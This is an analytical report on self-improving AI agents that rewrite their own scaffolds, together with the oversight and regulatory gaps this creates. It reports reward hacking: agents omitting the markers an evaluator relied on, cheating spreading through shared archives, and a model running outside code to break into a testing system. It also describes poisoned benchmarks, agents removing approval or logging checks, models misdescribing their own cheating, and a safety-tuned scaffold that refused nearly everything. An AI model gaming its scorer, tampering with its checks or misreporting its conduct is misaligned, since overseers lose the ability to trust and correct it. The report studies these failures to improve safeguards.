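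The developer seems to matter, since Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. One developer's models can still differ widely, as the three Google DeepMind models here show. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model studied attempted to cheat on some hacking exercises, with no clear trend by capability. The UK institute suspects that the details of training matter more than capability. In one exercise that was impossible because of a configuration error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing system.

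This strengthens the case for freezing a model that rarely cheats, because the loop then has fewer exploits to select from. Fewer may still be enough, however. Suppose that 0.8% of the edits a model proposed contained an exploit. Over 80 iterations, the length of a Darwin Gödel Machine run, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.992⁸⁰ ≈ 0.47

At 8.0% the chance would exceed 99%. Cheating rates on Gray Swan's tasks may not carry over to scaffold edits, and the loop keeps an exploit only if it raises the score and goes unnoticed. But searching many candidates for the highest score can turn a rare lapse into a permanent feature of the agent.

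Once the exploit is in the code, the model's honesty offers less protection. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that scored perfectly would have kept omitting its markers even with the most honest model available, because the model no longer decided whether to include them. An operator who replaces a model that cheats often with one that rarely does, but keeps the evolved scaffold, may also keep the old model's exploits.

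Asking a model whether it has cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about cheating it had detected, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

### Cheats in the shared record

Many self-rewriting systems keep an archive of earlier attempts, including failed ones, for later agents to learn from. The archive can pass on an exploit even after the evaluator has rejected it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads through a record of teammates' submissions. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents who saw a teammate's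 accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. The habit also carried over to a different problem, which agents started with an empty record. The cheating rate there was 70% among agents previously shown an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

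These agents were working on tasks, not editing scaffolds, but Vaid's results are relevant to any loop whose agents read old records. Selection normally removes a bad variant by giving it no descendants. But if the next agent can read how the variant cheated, it can repeat the exploit without being a descendant, even if a reviewer has marked the variant as rejected. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps low scorers in its archive and plans its edits from logs of past failures. Removing gamed attempts from the archive would presumably help, but it would leave human reviewers with a less complete record.

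The benchmark can also introduce lasting faults. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) shows that a poisoned benchmark can lead a self-modifying coding agent to write insecure code on new, harmless tasks of a similar kind, and that the fault often persists even after the agent evolves further on clean benchmarks. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the model and on how the agent improves itself.

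### Putting safety in the score

Selection could also make an agent safer if the evaluator measured safety. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks for each new version of their coding agent, and Zhang and colleagues propose something similar, but neither group included such tests in its main experiments. Rosser and Foerster (2025) did include them in the main experiments of *AgentBreeder*.

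AgentBreeder starts with seven human-designed scaffolds, each of which arranges calls to GPT-4o mini differently, for example as a debate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new scaffolds per generation by altering or combining earlier ones. The system groups scaffolds of similar design and picks parents from each group's Pareto front. A scaffold is on the front if no other in the group scores higher on capability or safety without scoring lower on the other. Very capable scaffolds, very safe ones and compromises between them can therefore all become parents.

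Rosser and Foerster measured safety by giving each scaffold prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and having a model judge the replies. They ran the system for 20 generations on each of three capability tests: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA. They also measured helpfulness on TruthfulQA, but the search did not use these scores. The table shows the most capable and the safest scaffold from each run, as percentages on held-out questions.

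| Run and scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, most capable | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| DROP, safest | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU, most capable | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| MMLU, safest | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA, most capable | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| GPQA, safest | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |

The best of the original scaffolds scored 40.8 for safety, so the search more than doubled that score with the same weights. On MMLU, a gain of 30 points in safety came with a loss of about one point in capability, which is within the margin of error. On DROP, a gain of 40 points in safety came with a loss of 17 in capability, and the safest scaffold did much worse than the best human design, which had scored 78.0. Rosser and Foerster write that their method maintained or improved capability, but on DROP that is true only compared with the weakest of the starting scaffolds.

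The GPQA run is another case of a gamed scorer, this time with safety as the target. The scaffold that scored 95.2 for safety replied that it couldn't help with almost anything outside its subject, which is safe but useless. Rosser and Foerster found this through the separate helpfulness test and chose another scaffold, which scored 36.8 for capability, 49.2 for safety and 86.8 for helpfulness. Their headline safety gain of 79.4% therefore averages two runs that roughly doubled the best original score with this one, which improved it by about a fifth.

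They also reversed the safety score so that harmful answers earned points. They never mentioned harm in their instructions to Claude, yet after ten generations the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the prompts, compared with 76.8% for the worst of the original designs. This is the most direct test of whether selecting on a score can give a scaffold an aim that isn't in any prompt, but the difference is about as large as the margin of error. The safety measurements were also unstable between experiments. One human-designed scaffold scored 18.0 for safety in the first experiment and the equivalent of 53.6 in this one.

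When Rosser and Foerster selected for capability alone, safety hardly changed, and if anything improved slightly. This is evidence against the idea that selecting for performance generally erodes safety. It is compatible with the AFlow result because the two searches arrived at different designs for different tasks, and AFlow's winner happened to include a step that discarded refusals. When a score omits safety, the effect on safety is left to chance and may range from negligible to severe.

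How safety enters the score also matters. Rosser and Foerster excluded scaffolds that gamed the safety test, then chose the best of the rest by adding their scores together. In a sum, a large gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. On DROP, that meant accepting the scaffold that scored 62.0. Robeyns and colleagues propose validating each agent before it may produce the next one, which would allow a minimum for each measure instead. A rule that no new version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the last would have ruled out AFlow's voting step, however well it did on the programming exercises.

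## Oversight of an agent that can edit its own checks

A rule that each new version must refuse at least as many harmful requests as before is useless if the agent can edit the rule. Freezing the weights does not protect that rule, or an approval prompt, log or safety instruction, if it is in the editable scaffold. Other checks are outside both the weights and the scaffold, such as those in the operating system, on a separate grading machine, or in an online service that decides which credentials to accept.

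### Checks that look like overhead

An agent can remove a check without any wish to escape oversight. SICA, the coding agent that could edit its own overseer, earned up to a quarter of its utility for speed, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. Suppose an agent with the same formula has to wait 60 seconds per problem for someone to approve a command. Removing the approval step raises its utility by

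0.25 × 60/300 = 0.05

Solving ten percentage points more problems would raise the total score by the same amount, so a loop that compares only total scores would rank the two improvements equally.

Logging takes time, and safety instructions use up context. Checks against rare events are the most at risk of removal, because they use time or context in nearly every test run without catching anything. Shah and Kathrotia warn that automatic pruning of code that never runs can remove such checks. They recommend fault-injection tests, which cause the rare failure on purpose, so that an edit removing the check fails the test.

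Optimisation can also add checks when the score rewards them. *HASTE* (2026) evolved scaffolds to withstand attacks, and the resulting scaffolds consistently combined written guidance with code that enforced it. One blocked any command that would turn off authentication and made the agent inspect a system's state before changing it. But if those checks remain in editable code, a later search that rewards only speed could remove them.

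Written rules are weak even when nobody edits them. In Shah and Kathrotia's bug-fixing experiment, the optimiser wrote a rule against finishing with an empty or untested patch. On 20 bugs from an unfamiliar codebase, the number of runs that ended that way then rose from three to six. It fell to zero when code, rather than a written rule, prevented the agent from finishing with such a patch.

For these reasons, Shah and Kathrotia say the editable scaffold should never control its own permissions, grader or audit logs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces policies in the operating system, where edits to the agent's own tools do not affect them. A programmer would understand a policy such as "run tests before committing", but to enforce it, someone has to specify which tests count and what happens if the files change after the tests run.

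A check outside the scaffold can still depend on information from inside it. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that got a perfect score without a repair did so by no longer recording the markers that its evaluator relied on, while leaving the evaluator itself unchanged. A log is more dependable if it comes from a component that the agent cannot change. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime that works this way. Only the runtime writes the log, and it stores each decision before the corresponding action starts.

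### What a readable change is worth

When the weights are frozen, the whole change to an agent is a diff, a list of added and removed lines that people can read. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, after they moved the gated scaffold to a stronger model, one run on the unfamiliar codebase ended without a test. They traced this to the checking code, which made an exception that let the agent keep an edit from its last permitted turn. Anyone who read the code could have found that exception before the run, and changing it would take a small edit.

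Readable scaffolds matter more as models become harder to monitor. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A diff helps only if the reviewer knows which version was running. Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, points out that a scaffold can change between releases, between runs and, when the agent edits it, during a run. Model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, don't record these changes. He proposes versioning the scaffold as part of the system and recording which model ran in which scaffold. Without such a record, an investigator may try to explain an agent's behaviour using instructions that weren't in force at the time.

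### More changes than people can read

Small scaffolds are easy to review. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, GPT-5.6 Sol expanded a 49-line scaffold to 430 lines over five rounds and to 524 after two more. One person could read all 524 lines in an afternoon. But production scaffolds run to tens of thousands of lines, and an agent can propose changes continuously.

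The same experiment limited the number of lines each round's edit could add, from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth, because in early trials without this limit the scaffold had accumulated patterns useful only for individual tasks. But deleted lines did not count towards the limit, so an agent could have removed a check of any length.

The admission test was also minimal. An edit had to change only the scaffold, include more than the agent's notes, and stay within the line limit, and the new version had to complete one run with a simulated model. A version that passed replaced the old one without having to score better. The scaffold that GPT-5.6 Luna evolved was worse than the one it started with. The procedure did not require anyone to read the changes, although all of them were readable.

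Models can do some of the reading, and Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tested how well in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They took recorded scaffold changes from three self-improving systems and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of extra edits. The two edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but one broke an obligation, for example by making a stored result differ from the real one. An auditing model was given the whole change and the original files, and had to identify the offending lines. The table shows the results for four of the auditors.

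| Auditor | Bad edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |

The test had 1,801 cases, so even the most expensive auditor cost about 14 cents per case. Reviewing false alarms would cost more. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 edits are bad. At the rates in this test, GPT-5.6 Sol would flag about 9 of the 10 bad edits and about 92 of the 990 harmless ones. A person would have to review 101 warnings to find nine real problems, and one bad edit would still get through. Real edits may be easier to clear, because Wang and colleagues designed each harmless edit to resemble a bad one. But Sol had also written some of the edits it audited.

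Wang and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Luna audit published records of real runs. It reported at least one problem in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 18.3% of AFlow's. These runs have no verified labels, so some findings are probably false alarms. The definition also ignores intent, so an honest bookkeeping error counts if it breaks an obligation. Still, the problems often persisted in the best agent's ancestry, where every descendant could inherit them.

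### Edits that are harmless one at a time

A reviewer can be right to approve each of two edits and still get a faulty scaffold. Shah and Kathrotia give the example of a new filter that shortens program output and a new check that reads error messages. Either works alone, but together the filter may cut off the message that the check has to read. Twenty accepted edits form 190 pairs, and some faults appear only when three or more edits are combined. Reviewers therefore have to test the combined version. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which changing every module at once produced a scaffold that did worse on held-out tasks than the original.

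If an operator tightens the safety rules but the archive keeps its old scores, an older, less safe variant may still look like the best parent for the next version. Fixing this requires retesting the archive, which takes more work the longer the agent has been running.

### What going back restores

L3M shows what carefully engineered rollback can do. It keeps an agent's memory, instructions and work in Git, which programmers use to store every version of their files. An operator can rewind an agent to an earlier turn, and the runtime restores the files that the agent's reversible actions changed. The runtime keeps the abandoned history, so investigators can still study what went wrong.

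Rewinding cannot recall a web request or code already sent to another server. If a crash comes after an action but before the runtime has recorded the result, the log shows that the action was due but not whether it happened, and someone has to check with the outside service. Eisenach and colleagues therefore decide in advance which actions need review. An agent may freely take actions that the runtime can undo or whose reach is already limited by the agent's permissions. Before any other action, it must discuss the proposal with a second model that has no tools. If they cannot find a safer way to do the same work, a person decides.

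Partial rollback can also mislead an operator. Tallam's hysteresis experiment suggested that an agent may keep much of its changed behaviour when someone restores its original instructions but leaves the memories it wrote under the altered instructions. Later edits may also depend on the one the operator wants to remove. To undo one bad change in round 5, an operator may have to give up everything the agent learned from then until round 20.

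### The Infinity Machine's safeguards

Ganesan divides the Infinity Machine into a kernel, which the agent cannot write to, and a "genome", which it can. The genome contains prompts, tools, skills, accumulated advice and the procedure for proposing edits. The kernel holds the scorers, hidden test data, archive, budget and admission test. It also records tool calls, so it does not rely on the agent to report them.

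For each proposed edit, Claude Opus 5.5 must state the evidence for it, the cause of the problem and the expected effect. The kernel checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome. It then tests the new version on visible and hidden tasks. The edit fails if either score, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.03, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much as the current one. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for human review.

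These limits apply to each edit separately, so small losses can add up. If the gate compares each new version only with the previous one, ten edits that each lose 0.03 could lower the score by 0.3. Five edits that each raised the cost by half would multiply it by about 7.6. Comparing every new version with the original as well would prevent this but also block some useful trade-offs. How the gate performs over many rounds is unknown, because it has evaluated only one completed self-edit.

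Holding large gains for review takes little work because they are rare, and it makes sense because a sudden jump often means that an agent has gamed its scorer. But a person would also have had to inspect GLM-5's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on AppWorld, which came from ordinary improvements. The rule also misses gaming that produces a modest gain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the faulty Darwin Gödel Machine agent beat the best honest one by only 0.165, so replacing the honest agent with the faulty one would not have triggered a review.

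Only a person can change a protected scorer, and doing so takes work. During the search for planets, Ganesan rewrote the scorer four times, twice to close loopholes that agents had exploited. Protection also preserves mistakes. In one of the autonomous runs, an agent wrote a scorer that gave larger sorting networks higher scores, although smaller ones are better. The starting network, with 186 components, scored 1.0, and the record network, with 180, scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would have treated it as worse. The kernel had checked that the scorer measured known examples correctly, but not that better examples got higher scores.

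Sandboxes and spending caps limit the damage from mistakes that the other checks miss. In the Infinity Machine, the local sandboxes have no network access, cannot write to system files and contain no hidden tests. Each research run may spend up to $4 on model calls by default, and the system checks the total before every call. The cap can end a run at any moment, so agents have to keep a usable solution saved. A separate spending limit on the computing service stopped a search for a better small language model when the search had closed 24% of the gap to its target. A cap also has to cover any agents that the first one starts. In L3M, a parent agent lends its subagents part of its own budget.

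Isolation can also hinder oversight. In the first autonomous run, the agent that chose the problem cited a record of 215. A second agent, with internet access and instructions to find faults, found that public solutions had already reached 223. Without this audit, the system could have reported a known solution as a discovery.

Limiting which modules an agent can edit makes changes easier to attribute, but someone has to guess in advance where the useful changes are. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* rejects such limits because they leave no room for mechanisms that the designers did not foresee. Searching without these limits takes extra trial runs, but later savings can cover their cost. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that their gated scaffold, which was cheaper to run than the original, would save enough to cover the cost of its 100 trial runs in fewer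 than 100 tasks.

### Proofs before loading

*Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) proposes a different division between what an agent may and may not change. In its system, ext, an agent writes policies for its own execution, such as when to compact its context. Before a policy loads, a verifier must prove that it satisfies specified rules. The agent can then adapt its scaffold to the task without a person reading every policy.

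In one demonstration, Opus 5.5 had to build a social-network server with its context limited to 100,000 tokens. The timing of compaction determined whether the build finished. Each setup ran only once, so the demonstration illustrates the benefit of flexible policies but doesn't measure it.

ext is modelled on eBPF, a part of Linux that lets small programs run inside the core of the operating system. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which uses eBPF to track what agents do with files, explains that eBPF's verifier checks each program before it loads. The verifier tries to establish that the program has bounded control flow, accesses memory only in valid ways, and uses the system's functions correctly. If it cannot establish this, it rejects the program, even if the program is safe. Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust the operating system, the verifier and the component that loads the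 program.

Rejections can be hard to fix. Yusheng Zheng and colleagues reproduced 235 of them for a paper whose abstract appears in the eBPF'26 workshop's *Schedule* (2026). In 47% of cases, the programmer got only a generic error code. Current language models, given the raw log, repaired between 0% and 37% of rejected programs at the first attempt. Showing them where the proof failed raised this by 11 to 21 percentage points. An agent that writes policies for ext could face similar difficulties, although ext's rules and error messages may be simpler.

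L3M applies proofs to permissions. An agent that keeps repeating a procedure can write it as a program in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. To read a directory or use the network, the program needs a token for that permission, and the program's type (a formal description of its inputs and outputs) lists the tokens it requires. The runtime gives the program only tokens the agent already holds. The agent can therefore add tools without gaining new permissions, and a reviewer can see what a program may do from its type, without reading the whole program.

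Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about new programs covers only the operations that a program names directly. Users have to trust other parts of the software, including some that process the program before the check. The build process, rather than a proof, prevents an agent from forging tokens. The theorems also cover an agent's authority but not its judgment. An agent may freely edit its own copy of its instructions, and it could use permitted tools for a purpose its users never intended.

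Oversight rules are also tedious to write and easy to get wrong. The benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026), a system for monitoring agents, has 24 rules plus many lists of exceptions, and seven of the rules only protect secrets. *Tether* therefore lets users check whether a policy prevents, say, secret data from reaching the agent's context. A language model drafts a proof, Lean checks it, and a successful proof covers action sequences of any length. The proof relies on the user's labels, so a secret file that the user forgot to label is unprotected even if the proof is valid.

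### How many tests it takes to accept an edit

Proofs work well for checking permissions, because people can specify permissions exactly. Whether an edit makes an agent better at its work is a statistical question. Wei and colleagues derive a rule for admitting edits from a standard inequality. The loss on a task ranges from 0 for complete success to 1 for complete failure. The measured change, Δ̂, is the average over m test tasks of the new scaffold's loss minus the current scaffold's. The true change, Δ, is the expected value of that difference over all tasks of the same kind. A negative change is an improvement.

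Each difference lies between −1 and 1. If the tasks are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that luck makes an edit look better than it is by more than t:

P(Δ − Δ̂ > t) ≤ e^(−mt²/2)

A self-rewriting agent gets many chances to be lucky. With at most K candidates in each of T rounds, there are up to KT comparisons. To keep the chance of any such error below δ, allow each comparison a chance of δ/(KT). Setting e^(−mt²/2) equal to δ/(KT) and solving for t gives the rule

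Δ ≤ Δ̂ + √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m)

which holds for all the comparisons at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The gate accepts an edit only if the right-hand side is negative, that is, if the measured improvement is larger than the square root.

Take five candidates in each of 20 rounds and δ = 0.05. Then KT/δ is 2,000, and its natural logarithm is about 7.6. With 500 tasks, the margin is

√(2 × 7.6/500) ≈ 0.174

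An edit that appears to improve the agent by 20 points passes, and its true gain is at least 2.6 points. One that appears to gain 10 points fails, because it might really make the agent up to 7.4 points worse. To confirm a gain of 5 points, the gate needs

m = 2 × 7.6/0.05² ≈ 6,100

tasks. These are fresh tasks for every round, so 20 rounds need about 122,000. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in total and would last for one round at the 17-point margin.

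Most published experiments fall far below this standard. Self-Harness used 21 hidden tasks for Terminal-Bench. With the same values of K, T and δ, 21 tasks could confirm only gains above 85 points, even if the tasks were fresh each time. Running each task twice reduces the noise from the agent's randomness but does not add independent tasks. The formula is cautious because it allows for an edit that changes the result on every task. If an edit affects only a few tasks, sharper inequalities could confirm the same gain with fewer tasks.

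Reusing the same tasks breaks the guarantee, because new edits are no longer independent of the test. Keeping the tasks secret does not solve this, because each decision to accept or reject an edit reveals a little about them. For example, a scaffold could store a list of yes-or-no answers to 500 hidden questions. In each round the agent flips a different answer, and a gate that accepts any improvement keeps the flip if the score rises. After 500 rounds the list is perfect for those questions but useless for new ones, and the agent has never seen a question. Real edits exploit this information much less efficiently, but Self-Harness also reuses its hidden set from round to round. Wei and colleagues recommend fresh tasks or statistical methods designed for repeated use.

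The rule applies to average performance on the kinds of task the agent has met so far. The gate may accept an edit that gains 30 points on half of them and loses 10 on the other half, because the true average gain is 10 points. The evaluator's loss may also differ from the one users care about, by up to η for each scaffold. It could then overstate the new version's performance by η and understate the old one's by η, so the measured gain has to be 2η larger. With 500 tasks and an η of 2 points, the threshold rises from 17.4 points to 21.4.

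A loss that records only completed tasks doesn't measure refusals. An operator can measure them separately with the same formula, which doubles the number of comparisons to 200. If the measured refusal rate stays the same, ruling out a true fall of more than 5 percentage points takes about 6,600 fresh harmful requests in each round, in addition to the ordinary tasks.

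## What safety frameworks and laws count as a change to a model

An operator who puts every edit through an admission test at least knows that the agent has changed, but the company that trained the model and the governments that regulate it may not. They depend on triggers, which are events that require someone to reassess the risks.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that the leading companies test their models with good scaffolds but schedule reassessments mostly around training. A scaffold that an agent rewrites between assessments would then go unexamined. Their description is fair for Google DeepMind's framework, only partly true of OpenAI's, and out of date for Anthropic's.

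### Three company frameworks

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google does a full assessment of each new frontier model before its first external release. Testers compare the model with thresholds for severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They try to use suitable scaffolds and enough computation to estimate what people are likely to build with the model. Google repeats the full assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. It runs a smaller check for such gains at the end of each post-training run.

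Rewriting a scaffold is not a post-training run, so it does not trigger that check. Google may test more often if progress is faster than expected, and it monitors models after release, but it does not commit to retesting when better scaffolds appear. However, a model reaches one of Google's thresholds for AI research when people have used it to speed up AI development substantially. Google expects such a speed-up to come from models integrated into workflows rather than from a model alone, so a speed-up caused by a better scaffold would count.

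OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies more broadly, to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risk. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues correctly quote one example, "any agentic system (including significant agents deployed only internally)" that substantially extends the capability frontier, but they leave out another that fits a self-rewriting agent better. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, also counts if it means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, even if the agent is not more capable than every other system.

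OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to watch for better scaffolds and revise its tests "as needed". That leaves a lot to judgment, and an internal advisory group decides unclear cases. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was preparing a new version of these rules.

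In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking. Internal tests over the previous few days had prompted the announcement. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access". The threshold therefore applies to a model together with its tools, but OpenAI tested for it because it had a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had been one level lower. If someone later built a scaffold that let Sol do the same things as Astra, Sol would meet the same threshold, but there would be no new model to prompt a test.

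Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but they quote a trigger from its changelog. That rule, adopted in October 2024, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of "post-training enhancements". Such enhancements can include better tools and scaffolds, so even the old rule was not only about training.

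Anthropic now reports on its models' risks mainly on a schedule. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of any model it has analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

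A scaffold rewrite might set off this third trigger, but the wording makes that doubtful. The comparison is between models, and a model with a new scaffold is still the model that Anthropic has already analysed. The regular reports will cover the rewrite either way, but each one describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. A change made the day after that date could go unreported for almost seven months, until the next report.

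These rules cover changes in an agent's goals less well than changes in its capability. Memories of ordinary bug fixes nearly halved SE-Agent's refusals of harmful requests but did not give the model a new capability. Such a change would not meet the first of Google's two conditions for a new assessment. It might count under OpenAI's rules if the company had introduced the memory as a new feature and its safeguards report had relied on refusals. Anthropic has committed to follow the safety measures described in its Risk Reports or record any departure. If an internal agent edited out a monitor that a report relied on, Anthropic would therefore have to record the departure, but it could do so only if someone noticed the edit.

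Google has one rule that could catch such changes. The company periodically reassesses a model's misalignment risk, with or without new training, once the model is good enough at stealth and at understanding its own situation that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control.

### Legal definitions of a modified model

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the AI systems that people build with them, and a scaffold is part of the system. Under the Act, a change to a system already on the market is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition does not require a change to the weights, so it could cover a hiring agent's rewrite of its own screening procedure.

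The Act's definition of a substantial modification matters mainly for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. A general coding agent is usually not one of them. For systems that continue to learn after release, the definition also excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the original assessment. A provider could use this exception for a narrow kind of self-editing, such as adding entries to a list of known suppliers. It would be much harder to use for an agent that may rewrite any part of its code, because nobody can describe those changes beforehand.

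Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, and so responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Darwin Gödel Machine did no further training on its underlying models, so by this measure it did not modify them, and a company could repeat such a run for years without becoming responsible for the models.

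The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the Act, comes closer to covering scaffolds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the code. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Its examples are further post-training, a serious incident, and a change in the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's own systems that materially increases risk. A scaffold that OpenAI rewrote for one of its products could count as the last of these.

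For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. This is slightly circular, because a company may not know whether a new scaffold has changed what the model can do until it runs the tests.

California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A developer could count scaffold changes, but the law does not require it to. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments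 of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries could mention an agent that had rewritten its scaffold inside the company, if the company had assessed it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and resemble California's law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why they share a focus on models. From 2028, Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large developers, whether or not they have trained anything that year. But if the auditor only checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, the audit will miss any scaffold change that the framework doesn't cover. California and New York also require reports of serious safety incidents, within 15 days and 72 hours respectively,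 but those come after something has gone wrong.

### An agent that doubles its score

Suppose a developer tests a new model on tasks related to making biological weapons. The model scores 20% with the best scaffold available. The developer considers 50% dangerous and has set an alert at 35% to give itself time to prepare. It releases the model. Over the next three months, an agent built on the model rewrites its own scaffold and reaches 40%, although nobody has changed the weights. The table shows what each set of rules would require, depending on who runs the agent.

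| Rules | The developer runs the agent | A customer runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | No scheduled check; extra tests are optional | The same |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | New assessment if the agent extends the frontier or makes old reports inapplicable | No new OpenAI deployment; the company may revise its tests |
| Anthropic's policy | Next Risk Report covers the model | The same |
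| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Updated report if the integration materially increases risk | Six-monthly decision on whether to update |
| EU one-third rule | Does not apply | No new duties, because there was no training |
| California's SB 53 | Depends on the developer's own definition | Probably nothing |

The agent has passed the alert level, and one more improvement of the same size would take it past the danger level. Yet only OpenAI's framework, the EU Code and SB 53 could require the developer to act because the scaffold changed, and all three largely let the developer decide which changes count.

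The right-hand column is even weaker. Anthropic's next report would cover the model, but it would show 40% only if Anthropic's testers had a scaffold as good as the customer's. Otherwise they would measure something near 20% again and reasonably conclude that nothing had changed.

Published experiments make a doubling look plausible, but they probably overstate the problem. Self-Harness more than doubled one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, but it started from a deliberately minimal scaffold. A developer that had tested with a good scaffold at release would have found much of that gain then. The relevant gap for these rules is between the best scaffold at release and the best one some months later. Few experiments measure this gap, and even fewer measure it on dangerous tasks.

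### Models that anyone can download

The model in that Self-Harness experiment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Its developer cannot know how many people are running it or with which scaffolds. If someone publishes a scaffold that doubles the model's score on a dangerous task, anyone running the model can use it the same day.

After reassessing a model that customers reach through a commercial interface, the developer can add filters, monitor for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Reassessing such a model is still useful for warning defenders, for example that they should repair certain kinds of software sooner.

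The frameworks therefore rely mainly on the decision to release a model's weights. OpenAI treats releasing an existing model's weights as a change in deployment that can require a new assessment, in which testers should also try fine-tuning the model, since attackers will be able to. Google notes that a release may let people remove a model's safeguards, but allows one if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Neither company says how much it would add to a model's score to allow for scaffolds that do not exist yet. That allowance should be larger for an open model, which may stay in use for years, than for a model the developer can update next month.

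One advantage of open weights is that universities, governments and security companies can retest the model with every new scaffold without the developer's permission. They can retest a closed model only as long as the developer offers it.

### A safety margin at release

The simplest remedy is to assume at release that scaffolds will improve. If s is the tested score, g the largest gain expected before the next assessment and T the danger level, the developer treats the model as safe only if

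s + g < T

With s = 20, T = 50 and g = 15, the model in the example passes. The actual gain was 20, so the margin was too small, but not by enough to change the result.

Choosing g is difficult. In the Self-Harness experiments, GLM-5 gained only 1.5 points on repairing code but 36.7 on working across several applications. With a danger level of 50%, a margin based on the larger figure would flag every model that scored above about 13%. Developers would then apply burdensome protections to many harmless models or, more likely, stop taking the margin seriously.

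Anthropic's first policy similarly called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that in one domain its tests had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the fixed figure in 2024. The buffer was meant to cover progress from larger models, which is smoother than the progress a scaffold rewrite may produce. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that no fixed buffer is enough if an agent can enlarge its reachable set between assessments, because the buffer would have to cover growth that nobody is measuring.

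### Retesting on a schedule

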